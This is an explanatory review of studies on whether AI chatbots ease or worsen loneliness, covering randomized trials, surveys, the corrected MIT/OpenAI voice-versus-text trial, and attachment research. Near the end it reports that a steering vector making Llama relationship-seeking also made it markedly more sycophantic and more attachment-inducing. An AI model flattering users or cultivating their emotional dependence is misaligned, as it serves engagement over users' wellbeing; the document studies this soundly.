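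| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot did about as well as a person, even though it ran on a version of GPT-3, which is primitive by today's standards. But the person was a stranger doing the same online study for three dollars, which is a low standard for human company. The groups were also small. The drop in loneliness after YouTube was not statistically significant, but the chatbot's lead over YouTube could also be due to chance.

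A later experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing because everyone typed to GPT-4, given one of three sets of instructions. A caring companion called Jessie reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses reduced it by 2.1. A chatbot that could only help with grammar, sums and unit conversion made no difference, so having something to do for 15 minutes can't explain the companion's effect. Its human name may have helped, though, since the other two were called "AI assistant" and labelled their messages as AI-generated. People who used the companion also felt far more "heard" than the others (71 points out of 100, compared with 25 for the assistant), and the researchers' analysis suggests this explained most of its advantage.

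De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before each chat to 30.7 after it. Loneliness also fell over the week, at about the same rate as in a control group that only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The researchers suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring.

The companion's relief seems to have worn off between sessions. People came to each new chat about as lonely, on average, as those who never chatted. Short-term relief is still useful, but seven chats didn't seem to reduce loneliness lastingly. The control group also improved, so simple before-and-after results can mislead. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and their loneliness declined. Some of that decline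 might have happened without the chatbot.

### Two to four weeks of daily use

For *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia followed 296 first-term students for two weeks. Some texted daily with a supportive chatbot, some with a student they didn't know, and some kept a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and seemed to ease bad moods, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end.

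Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as get it, and nobody can do much for a chatbot. A simpler explanation is that the students paired with each other had met briefly in person beforehand, so they had gained an acquaintance on campus who might introduce them to others. Students also have plenty of chances to meet people. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might still help those who don't, such as isolated older adults.

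A much larger trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults (12,365 in total, according to Osmonbekov) to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the people who had talked to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they still rated the conversations as pleasant.

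Before the trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik explained why talking to AI might help or harm people (*Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, 2026). It might help them sort out their worries and make them readier to see friends, or it might keep them dwelling on problems and replace time with other people. The results fit both of the harmful possibilities. Fréget told *Fortune* that AI might also reinforce a grievance and leave someone less inclined to call a friend or go out to dinner.

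The trial doesn't isolate the effect of the AI, however. The control group had no daily task, so the harm might come from spending time on one's troubles every day, with or without a chatbot. A group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have tested this. The effect may also be small. The researchers had planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations, which hardly anyone would notice.

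Sample size also explains why the French and Canadian results needn't conflict. If each of Li's three groups had about 100 students, the standard error of the difference between two group averages would be about 0.14 standard deviations. Li's study might therefore have missed an effect several times larger than the smallest one the French trial could detect.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break made people slightly less lonely, and they met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after going back to AI, they were still less lonely than the one-day control group.

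Hardly any of this can be due to people giving up an artificial friend, because 84 per cent of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. Their written answers suggest that they asked other people for help when they couldn't use ChatGPT. Someone who asks a colleague for help with a spreadsheet, for example, may end up having lunch with them. The statistical evidence is fairly weak, since a difference this large would turn up about three times in 100 if the break had no effect. Participants also knew they were taking a break and may have made an effort to use the time well. But if the result holds up, some of the loneliness that chatbots cause may come from uses that people don't think of as emotional.

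### Surveys of people who choose chatbots

In trials, researchers study people they have assigned to use a chatbot. To study people who choose to use one, they have to rely on observation, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

In a study of Character.AI published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship. People who used it this way had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a great deal. PhillyVoice gave a correlational finding of this kind a causal headline, *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026).

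A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the app lowered people's well-being, whether people who already felt low went there for company, or whether depression led to both the app use and the low well-being. The well-being score also included questions about loneliness, social support and belonging, and people with few friends will tend to score lower on those regardless of their chatbot use.

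Two other results in the study count against reading it as evidence that companion apps harm lonely people. Across all users, those who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being. People with small social networks were only slightly more likely to seek companionship, and network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in who did so.

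Surveying the same people repeatedly shows whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. If someone who begins confiding in a chatbot in spring is lonelier by autumn, the autumn loneliness can't have caused the confiding. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) asked more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia about their chatbot use and loneliness four times over a year.

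The relationship between chatbot use and loneliness depended on how loneliness was measured. On a single question about emotional isolation, people whose social use of chatbots increased tended to become lonelier later. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt afterwards.

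Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, that it was intuitive for lonely people to turn to AI, but that the more surprising and important finding was that doing so might make them lonelier. Both may well be true, and each could reinforce the other. But the evidence for the second finding rests on one question, and knowing that chatbot use came before the increase in loneliness does not rule out other causes. For example, someone who separates from a partner in February may be talking to chatbots by May and be loneliest in September, when friends have stopped checking on them. The French trial is better evidence that AI can increase loneliness, because a separation was equally likely in either of its groups.

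### Choosing between a person and a chatbot

People in distress don't always get the listener they want. A friend may be asleep at 3 a.m., and someone may end up with ChatGPT who would rather have had a human being. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied what happens then. (They are not the team that trained warm models.)

After a preliminary survey, the researchers ran two experiments with about 850 Americans each. Participants wrote about an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a listener, regardless of preference, and told them whether it was an AI or a person. Participants exchanged text messages with their listener for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in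 the other. The human listeners and the AI got the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

About two-thirds of participants chose the AI. Overall, participants expected a human to be more supportive but also more judgemental. Those who chose the AI expected it to be almost two points less judgemental than a person on a seven-point scale, and nearly as supportive. Those who chose a person expected humans and AI to be equally non-judgemental.

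People who chose the AI and got it enjoyed the conversation more than those who chose it but got a person (by 1.1 points out of seven). They were also more satisfied with the conversation (by 1.2 points) and found their listener more empathetic. Among people who chose a person, those who got the AI were also somewhat more satisfied, but they didn't enjoy the conversation more or find their listener more empathetic. A language model rated the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not the user had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people perceived the messages.

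Many earlier experiments had found that people rate supportive messages from AI above those from humans. These results suggest that the average ratings hide a split between people who are happy to confide in a machine and people who aren't.

After the conversation, 70.1 per cent of participants who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that people tend to stay with the kind of listener they have just had, and they worry that easy access to AI will gradually draw people away from each other.

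The participants' original choices, calculated here from the number of people in each group, put the result in a different light.

| Assigned listener | Chose AI before (%) | Would choose AI next time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7 | 70.1 |
| Human stranger | 62.2 | 45.5 |

Talking to the AI barely changed the total. Most of the gap arose because people who had talked to a stranger moved towards the human option. The question's wording changed slightly, from "another participant" to "a human stranger", but that probably made the human option sound less inviting.

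Their ratings suggest why they changed their preference. After talking to a person for five minutes, they found humans much less judgemental than they had expected, by 1.2 points. Fear of judgement was one of the main reasons for choosing the AI, so a decent conversation with a stranger removed much of their reason to prefer it. The AI also exceeded expectations, particularly for emotional support, which won over some people who had originally wanted a human, but others switched the other way.

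These experiments may overstate how well strangers provide support, because the researchers left out conversations in which the partner dropped out or wrote hardly anything, and this happened much more often with humans than with the AI. In real life, people who rely on others sometimes get no reply. But a stranger is also a poor substitute for the friends, partners and therapists people usually confide in. The human listeners knew nothing about the person they were consoling, and they wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. We can't tell from these experiments how many people would have chosen a chatbot over someone close to them.

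### Preferences after a month

The same paper reports preferences from the 28-day ChatGPT trial, in which 981 people talked to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would talk to about personal issues. They could choose both AI and people, and "people" could include people they knew.

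| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after (%) | Would choose a person, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 → 43.2 | 82.6 → 72.3 |
| Anything | 24.9 → 34.4 | 80.5 → 75.1 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 → 19.0 | 83.1 → 81.6 |

A month of daily conversation about impersonal subjects left preferences almost unchanged, so getting used to ChatGPT doesn't explain the shift, which happened only when people talked to it about themselves. Those who could discuss anything sometimes did so without being told to, and about one in ten of their conversations involved emotional support. Their interest in AI rose clearly more than the non-personal group's, but their smaller loss of interest in people could be due to chance.

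This is stronger evidence than the five-minute experiments that AI can draw people away from human listeners, because here the share of participants choosing a person fell. Still, nearly three-quarters of the personal group would choose a person at the end, and many participants added AI without giving up on humans. Participants also stated preferences, and the study did not record whom they actually called when something went wrong.

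In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a report on the same trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) detected no significant effect of the assigned topic on loneliness or on time spent with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether they would have been less lonely without it, a comparison the French trial did make.

### Attachment and addiction

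A 2026 review argues that research has not shown strong bonds with chatbots to be attachments or addictions in the true sense, though people often call them that. The evidence so far supports this caution.

In psychology, attachment is a lasting bond with a particular individual, like the one a small child has with a parent. People try to stay close to that individual, turn to them for comfort when distressed, feel more confident in the world because of them, and suffer when separated from them. No one else can fully replace them. Addiction, by contrast, involves craving, loss of control, and continuing despite serious harm.

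*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* takes the opposing view, that AI companions are "hyper" attachment figures. It argues this partly on the grounds that they serve as a safe haven, the psychologists' term for someone to turn to in distress. It cites people who report relief from loneliness, and experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling, YouTube or a task-based assistant did, and about as much as a human stranger did.

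Feeling comforted by a chatbot isn't by itself a sign of attachment. People got as much relief from talking to an anonymous survey worker for 15 minutes, which is too short a time to form an attachment.

What people call their chatbot is also inconclusive. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 11.8 per cent of Character.AI users described the relationship in romantic terms, but the researchers note that romance on the app can be part of a role-play. Earlier research they cite provides stronger evidence. It found that Replika users felt their chatbot had emotional needs and that they had obligations towards it, which people don't usually feel about a source of entertainment. This finding also complicates Li's point about giving support, since some users evidently believe they are giving it.

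The case that chatbots are addictive has similar gaps. Heavy use alone does not establish addiction. On Character.AI, the heaviest users reported higher well-being unless they were there mainly for companionship, whereas we might expect them to be the worst off if chatbots were generally addictive. Young adults who called themselves dependent also mostly rejected questionnaire items modelled on addiction. These findings do not rule out addiction in a small minority, which averages would hide.

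A direct test of attachment would take the chatbot away from people who use it for companionship. Zhao and colleagues showed that this is possible, but their participants mostly used AI for work, so we could have learned little about attachment from whether they missed it. Researchers could randomly assign some companion-app users to take a break from their chatbot, and give some of those users a different but equally friendly one. If the new chatbot served them just as well, they were attached to being listened to rather than to a particular companion. If they missed the old one as people miss a friend, it would be right to describe them as attached to it.

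Whether someone's dependence on a chatbot is a bad habit or an attachment would matter in practice, because a break that helps with a habit could feel like a bereavement to someone who is attached. But people can suffer without fitting either definition. A widower who lies awake because his chatbot is offline is emotionally dependent on it, however psychologists classify the bond.

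## Whether voice makes people more dependent than text

The main evidence on whether voice makes people more dependent than text comes from the 28-day ChatGPT trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which also compared text with two kinds of voice. The researchers now report no significant difference between voice and text on any of their four outcomes, although a concerned-sounding voice seems more likely than words on a screen to create a bond with people who confide in a chatbot. They have withdrawn the surprising result the trial became known for, that at low levels of use, people who talked to ChatGPT ended up less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed.

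### The 28-day ChatGPT trial

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Each participant got a new ChatGPT account for the five-minute daily conversations and earned $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions. The first had text, without Advanced Voice Mode, which was then ChatGPT's newest way of talking. The second had Advanced Voice Mode with instructions to be professional and emotionally distant (the neutral voice). The third had the same voice mode with instructions to be more engaging than usual.

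The researchers combined each of the three versions with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal and open), splitting the 981 participants into nine groups of at least 99 people. For personal topics, people got a daily prompt such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory". For non-personal topics, they got a practical prompt, such as a request for help with budgeting.

Questionnaires measured four outcomes, each scored as an average of several answers.

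| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range of scores | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8 | 1 to 4 | Start of the trial |
| Socialising with real people | LSNS-6 | 0 to 5 | Start of the trial |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | ADS-9 | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | PCUS | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

Before starting, the researchers registered two questions: whether people with the engaging voice would differ from the other two groups on these outcomes, and whether the assigned topic would matter.

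### The first result and the correction

Fang, Liu and colleagues posted the first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* on 21 March 2025. In that version, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but the advantage shrank as use increased. According to OpenAI's report on the same analysis, both voices were associated with less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use for a given amount of use. However, people who used the neutral voice for longer socialised less and had more problematic use than people who typed.

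News coverage simplified this. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* reported that brief conversations seemed to make people feel better and that longer daily use often made them feel worse.

Fang and colleagues revised the paper on 2 October 2025. The new abstract states that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions", which covers both the kind of voice and the assigned topic. It still reports that people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every condition, and that people who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

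The correction applies to the four outcomes in the table. It doesn't conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding, from the same trial, that personal conversations made people more willing to confide in an AI.

Later researchers have begun to cite the corrected result. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026), for instance, cites the trial as finding no significant effect of voice on loneliness or socialising. But the old result is still in OpenAI's report and in news stories from spring 2025, and readers who find it there can't tell that the researchers later changed their conclusion.

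### Controlling for time spent

The first analysis compared people with voice and people with text who had used ChatGPT for the same amount of time. Otherwise, a difference between the groups might only reflect how long they talked. But being assigned voice or text itself changed how much people used ChatGPT. According to the first version of the paper, people with text averaged 4.35 minutes a day, while the two voice groups averaged 5.56 and 6.16, or 28 and 42 per cent more.

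An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose neither voice nor text affects loneliness. Researchers randomly assign 100 people to each, and each group has 20 very lonely people (scoring 3), 40 somewhat lonely people (scoring 2) and 40 who are not lonely (scoring 1). Because typing is more work than talking, only the very lonely use text for long, while both the very lonely and the somewhat lonely use voice for long.

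| | Text: people | Text: average loneliness | Voice: people | Voice: average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long use | 20 | 3.00 | 60 | 2.33 |
| Short use | 80 | 1.50 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Everyone | 100 | 1.80 | 100 | 1.80 |

The voice and text groups are equally lonely overall, as they should be. But among long users, people with voice appear 0.67 points less lonely than people with text, and among short users they appear 0.5 points less lonely. A researcher who held use constant would wrongly conclude that voice relieves loneliness. Voice only moved the somewhat lonely people from short use to long use. This lowered average loneliness among both short and long users, because the people who moved were lonelier than the remaining short users but less lonely than the other long users.

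Random assignment made the two groups comparable as a whole, but it did not make their long users comparable. Adjusting for age or gender is safe because the assignment can't change them, but adjusting for something it does change can make a difference appear where none exists. A regression that includes minutes of use makes the same kind of comparison as the table, but with many more rows.

In the real trial, heavier users were lonelier and more dependent and had more problematic use, and these were the three outcomes on which voice looked better than text. This bias would produce that pattern. The bias may not fully explain the original finding, but it makes the finding very weak evidence that voice helps.

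Controlling for time spent can also hide harm from voice. Suppose an engaging voice leads a man to talk to a chatbot for an hour a day when he would have typed for ten minutes, and the extra time makes him dependent. Comparing him with people who type for an hour a day would miss this effect of voice, because the extra time would affect them too.

A minute of speech is also not equivalent to a minute of typing. Phang and colleagues point out that someone typing may put several questions in one message and get all the answers at once, while someone talking may ask them one at a time. Five minutes of voice chat may therefore contain less conversation than four minutes of text chat.

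The number of tests was another weakness. Comparing two voices with text on four outcomes takes eight tests. If voice had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34 per cent. Testing whether each difference changed with use adds eight more tests and raises the chance to 56 per cent. These figures are rough because the outcomes are related, but a few significant results among so many tests are not surprising.

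### Voice and personality

The corrected result still does not isolate the effect of voice, because the two voice versions also had special instructions about personality. People given the neutral voice instead of text got a chatbot that spoke and also had a reserved manner. If hearing a voice increases dependence and a reserved manner reduces it, the two effects could cancel out.

The conversations suggest that comparing text with voice doesn't isolate the effect of sound, because ChatGPT's replies also differed. OpenAI's software found more signs of emotion, such as pet names or personal questions, in ChatGPT's replies to the text group than in its replies to either voice group. The engaging voice had more of these signs than the neutral one, as intended, but the users' own messages did not show the same difference. Comparing the two voices doesn't isolate sound either, since both groups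 could hear ChatGPT and only its personality differed. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same replies and have half the participants hear them, as Cohn and colleagues did when they found that a voice made answers seem more accurate.

People in the voice groups could also type, because the researchers had no way to turn text off. Nearly 70 per cent of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before the trial. Some people in the voice groups may have gone back to typing, which would make the voice and text groups more alike.

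### What the trial could have missed

The trial's finding of "no significant effect" is stronger evidence against a large average effect of voice than against a small one. The trial had about 327 people for each of the three versions. By the formula in the first section, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.08 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a true difference of 0.1. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes the comparison more precise, but the French trial of personal AI conversations needed thousands of people to look for smaller effects.

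The researchers may have missed an effect of any size because they first gave the dependence questionnaire at the end of the first week. If the engaging voice raised dependence by half a point during that week and no further, the starting and final scores would both include the increase, so the change between them would be zero.

Many people also dropped out of the study, with fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 recruits finishing it. If people who disliked talking to a machine were more likely to quit the voice groups, those who remained would be unusually fond of it, and the groups would no longer be comparable. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which is reassuring, but people could still have left them for different reasons.

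The trial's main limitation is that participants used the chatbot so little. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day across all groups, according to the first version of the paper, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Most were doing a paid task and aimed for roughly the minimum required. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who choose to spend every evening talking to a companion app.

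### Why heavier users fared worse

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT had worse outcomes, and this finding remained after the revision. In OpenAI's report, the heaviest users socialised less by the end of the trial and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. These results do not show that the extra time harmed them, because nobody assigned it.

Something that happens during the study could make a person both lonelier and a heavier user. A woman whose flatmate moves out in the second week, for example, may be lonelier by the fourth and have more empty evenings in which to talk to ChatGPT. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start wouldn't account for this, because the flatmate still lived with her then. Part of the link between heavier use and problematic use may also be almost a matter of definition, since people who use the product a lot will tend to score higher on a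 questionnaire about excessive use. Cathy Mengying Fang, the lead author, warned against taking the results as proof that more use causes harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

Being assigned to voice raised use by one to two minutes a day, and the voice groups did not end up detectably worse off. This is only weak evidence against the idea that every extra minute does serious harm, because the increase was very small, some of it may only reflect the slower pace of speech, and voice could have had benefits that offset any harm.

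On average, participants were less lonely and socialised less after the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so ChatGPT may not have caused either change.

Two other trials included a group that was not asked to use a chatbot, and their results differ. In the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. Osmonbekov reported that they also spent less time in person with friends and family. This is much better evidence of harm than the link between heavy use and loneliness in the ChatGPT trial. However, the French trial tested the effect of having daily personal conversations at all, not of having longer ones, and Osmonbekov describes the conversations as typed.

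The second is *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), which had people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either using a companion chatbot or playing word games. Both groups did their task on about 6.6 days a week. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Its users had a stronger desire to connect with other people than the word-game players after one week (1.95 against 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49), but not after three. If the chatbot were replacing people, we would expect a weaker desire to connect, but the trial tested several outcomes, so this temporary difference may be due to chance.

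The control groups may explain part of the disagreement, because the word-game players had a daily task of their own and the French control group did not.

### Emotional use among heavy voice users

OpenAI also studied people who used ChatGPT of their own accord. Its software made about 36 million automatic judgements on more than 3 million conversations, without anyone at the company reading them. (An abstract by Phang and colleagues on MIT's website gives more than 4 million.)

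A language model first answered five broad questions about each conversation, such as whether it suggested loneliness or dependence on ChatGPT for emotional support. If any answer was yes, the model then answered the related questions from a list of 20 narrower ones. Some concerned the user, such as whether they expressed affection, and others concerned ChatGPT, such as whether it called the user "honey" or "sweetie". The researchers checked the model's answers against only a small set of examples, and they describe the results as showing general patterns, not as an accurate reading of any one conversation.

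In an early test on 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But these people had chosen how to talk to ChatGPT, and people who want company may be more likely to choose voice than people who want a spreadsheet formula. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, voice had no such lead. Most of the gap in ordinary use therefore probably comes from who uses voice and what they use it for.

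The main analysis followed heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode for three months. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any day joined the group and stayed in it. The researchers focused on the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80 per cent of their conversations in English. Most of these users showed most signs of emotion rarely or never, often in less than 1 per cent of their conversations. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and in more than half of conversations for a few people.

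Even among people who talk to ChatGPT a lot, emotional use is concentrated in a small minority. These people would barely affect an average across all users, or the results of a trial in which most participants talk for five minutes a day.

Signs of emotion became less common or stayed level over time for most heavy users, but became more common for a small group. The researchers had no information about these users' lives, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was ChatGPT's behaviour or something like a break-up.

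In November 2024, OpenAI also surveyed heavy voice users and a random sample of other voice users, and got 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them. Only a minority in either group saw it as a friend or preferred it to talking face to face. The researchers could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people, and those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affection and sought more support in their conversations.

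The survey probably missed some of the most relevant users. It appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, and users could ignore the survey.

None of this can show whether heavy voice users are more dependent than heavy typists, because OpenAI compared heavy voice users with other voice users and did not follow a matching group who typed.

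### Later comparisons

A later experiment, *Future You* (2025), also found little difference between voice and text. People talked with an AI version of their older self through text, voice or an animated figure. The three versions had equivalent psychological and emotional effects, but people talked about different things. Text conversations were more about goals and plans, while conversations with the voice and the animated figure were more about feelings and personal life.

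That difference could affect dependence. By leading people to talk about personal subjects, voice might gradually make them more inclined to confide in an AI, as the personal prompts did in the ChatGPT trial. Nobody has shown that it does. A test would have to let users choose their own subjects and run for months, comparing people who use voice with people who type and people who have no chatbot.

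A new trial would also need to test a current voice mode. GPT-Live can murmur agreement while someone is still talking, as a sympathetic listener might, and the voice mode in the ChatGPT trial had no comparable feature.

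## How attachment grows with repeated use

To see how attachment to a chatbot develops, researchers have to follow people through many conversations and ask whether they enjoy the conversations and whether they would miss them.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, since people return to restaurants they enjoy, but one can occur without the other. A man may, for example, reach for his phone 50 times a day and enjoy hardly any of it.

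A growing gap between the two may be a sign of dependence, because something other than enjoyment must be bringing the person back. In severe cases, such as drug addiction or compulsive gambling, people carry on despite serious harm. In milder and much more common cases, the activity takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

The gap doesn't prove dependence. Excitement also fades in a good marriage while the couple come to need each other more, and nobody would call that a disorder if both are better off. So researchers also need to measure whether people benefit from what they keep going back to.

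In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured liking, wanting and well-being in the same trial. Between April and June 2025, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

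The researchers randomly varied how strongly the model encouraged a relationship with users, whether users discussed their own lives or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions, so comparisons between those two groups are weaker evidence.

### Adjusting the model from the inside

The team used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model whose inner workings researchers can alter. Llama represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it recalculates at each layer before choosing the next token. The team looked for a steering vector, another list of the same length, that would shift those numbers to make Llama more relationship-seeking.

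To find it, they used thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one inviting a personal bond and the other avoiding it. A training program adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If *h* is the model's list of numbers at layer 31 and *v* is the steering vector, the altered list is

*h* + λ*v*

where λ (lambda) sets the strength. Suppose one number in *v* is 0.2. At a strength of +0.5, the software adds 0.1 to the matching number in *h*, and at −1 it subtracts 0.2. The trial used five strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At zero, Llama behaved as usual.

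At positive strengths, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have its own experiences and showed interest in the user. If the user mentioned a bad day at work, it might reply that it had been wondering how they were doing. At negative strengths, it might just list ways to handle a difficult manager.

Written instructions would have been simpler, but participants could have undone them. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered versions of Llama shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people also found that the model seemed more relationship-seeking with each increase in steering strength, with little loss of coherence.

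The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as friendlier. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of strengths. Participants may therefore have been responding partly to the model agreeing with them more.

### How liking changed

After each conversation, people rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. The relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) scored 11 points higher than the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1) after the first conversation, but only 4 points higher after the twentieth.

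Only about half of that change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking versions, whose rating fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from the relationship-avoiding versions, whose rating rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points. Anna Gausen, who works on the same team at the UK AI Security Institute, told a conference that "liking decreases while wanting increases" (Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*). That is true of the relationship-seeking versions, but the decrease was small, and people came to like the relationship-avoiding versions more.

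People found relationship-seeking models and the other kind equally helpful throughout the month. Conversations about personal matters followed much the same course as conversations with relationship-seeking models. They were more engaging than policy debates at first, but that advantage disappeared. Over the whole month, people rated personal conversations 4 points less helpful than policy debates.

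Companies often train chatbots by asking people which of several replies they prefer, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Someone who compares the versions on the first day will favour the relationship-seeking ones far more than someone who has used them for a month. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on first impressions could make chatbots friendlier than users would want in the long run.

### How wanting changed

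The main measure of wanting was how strongly participants agreed each Friday with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". The table shows the differences, on scales from 0 to 100, between people who used relationship-seeking versions of the AI and people who used relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
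| Feeling that the model understood them | +10.3 |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it, or acting on what it said | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

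People became most attached to the model at a relationship-seeking strength of +0.5. At that level, they also saw it most strongly as a friend and were most interested in future AI companionship. At +1, they liked the model less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A model that talks about its childhood may cause similar discomfort.

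Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but the evidence that attachment grows with repeated use is weaker. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week in every group, and slightly faster when the model was more relationship-seeking, but the rise came mostly in the last week. On the first three Fridays, people knew they would talk to the model again on Monday. On the fourth, they were about to lose it for good, along with some easy work at £12 an hour. The jump may reflect this coming loss more than a steadily growing bond. The loss doesn't explain the 6-point gap between the two kinds of model, since everyone faced it.

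At the end of the study, participants could finish at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the model. Forty-four per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session (roughly 44 per cent of people against 28). But relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16 per cent felt worse about it afterwards.

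A month with a relationship-seeking model raised people's interest in AI companionship, while a single session made no clear difference. Repetition may explain this, but the first group answered right after their last conversation and the second group a month after their only one, so a single session may have had an effect that wore off.

### People who liked it less and wanted it more

The researchers also looked at whether each person's liking and sadness rose or fell over the month.

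| Pattern | Share of participants (%) |
|---|---|
| Liking and sadness both rose | 45.2 |
| Liking and sadness both fell | 18.1 |
| Liking rose, sadness fell | 13.8 |
| Liking fell, sadness rose | 23.0 |

Kirk and colleagues treat falling liking combined with rising sadness as a sign that dependency is forming. Nearly a quarter of users showed this pattern, but that does not establish that they were all becoming dependent. Liking fell for 41 per cent of people and sadness rose for 68 per cent, so if the two changes were unrelated, we would expect 28 per cent to show both. The actual figure is lower because liking and sadness tended to move together. The method also counts a tiny fall in liking the same as a large one.

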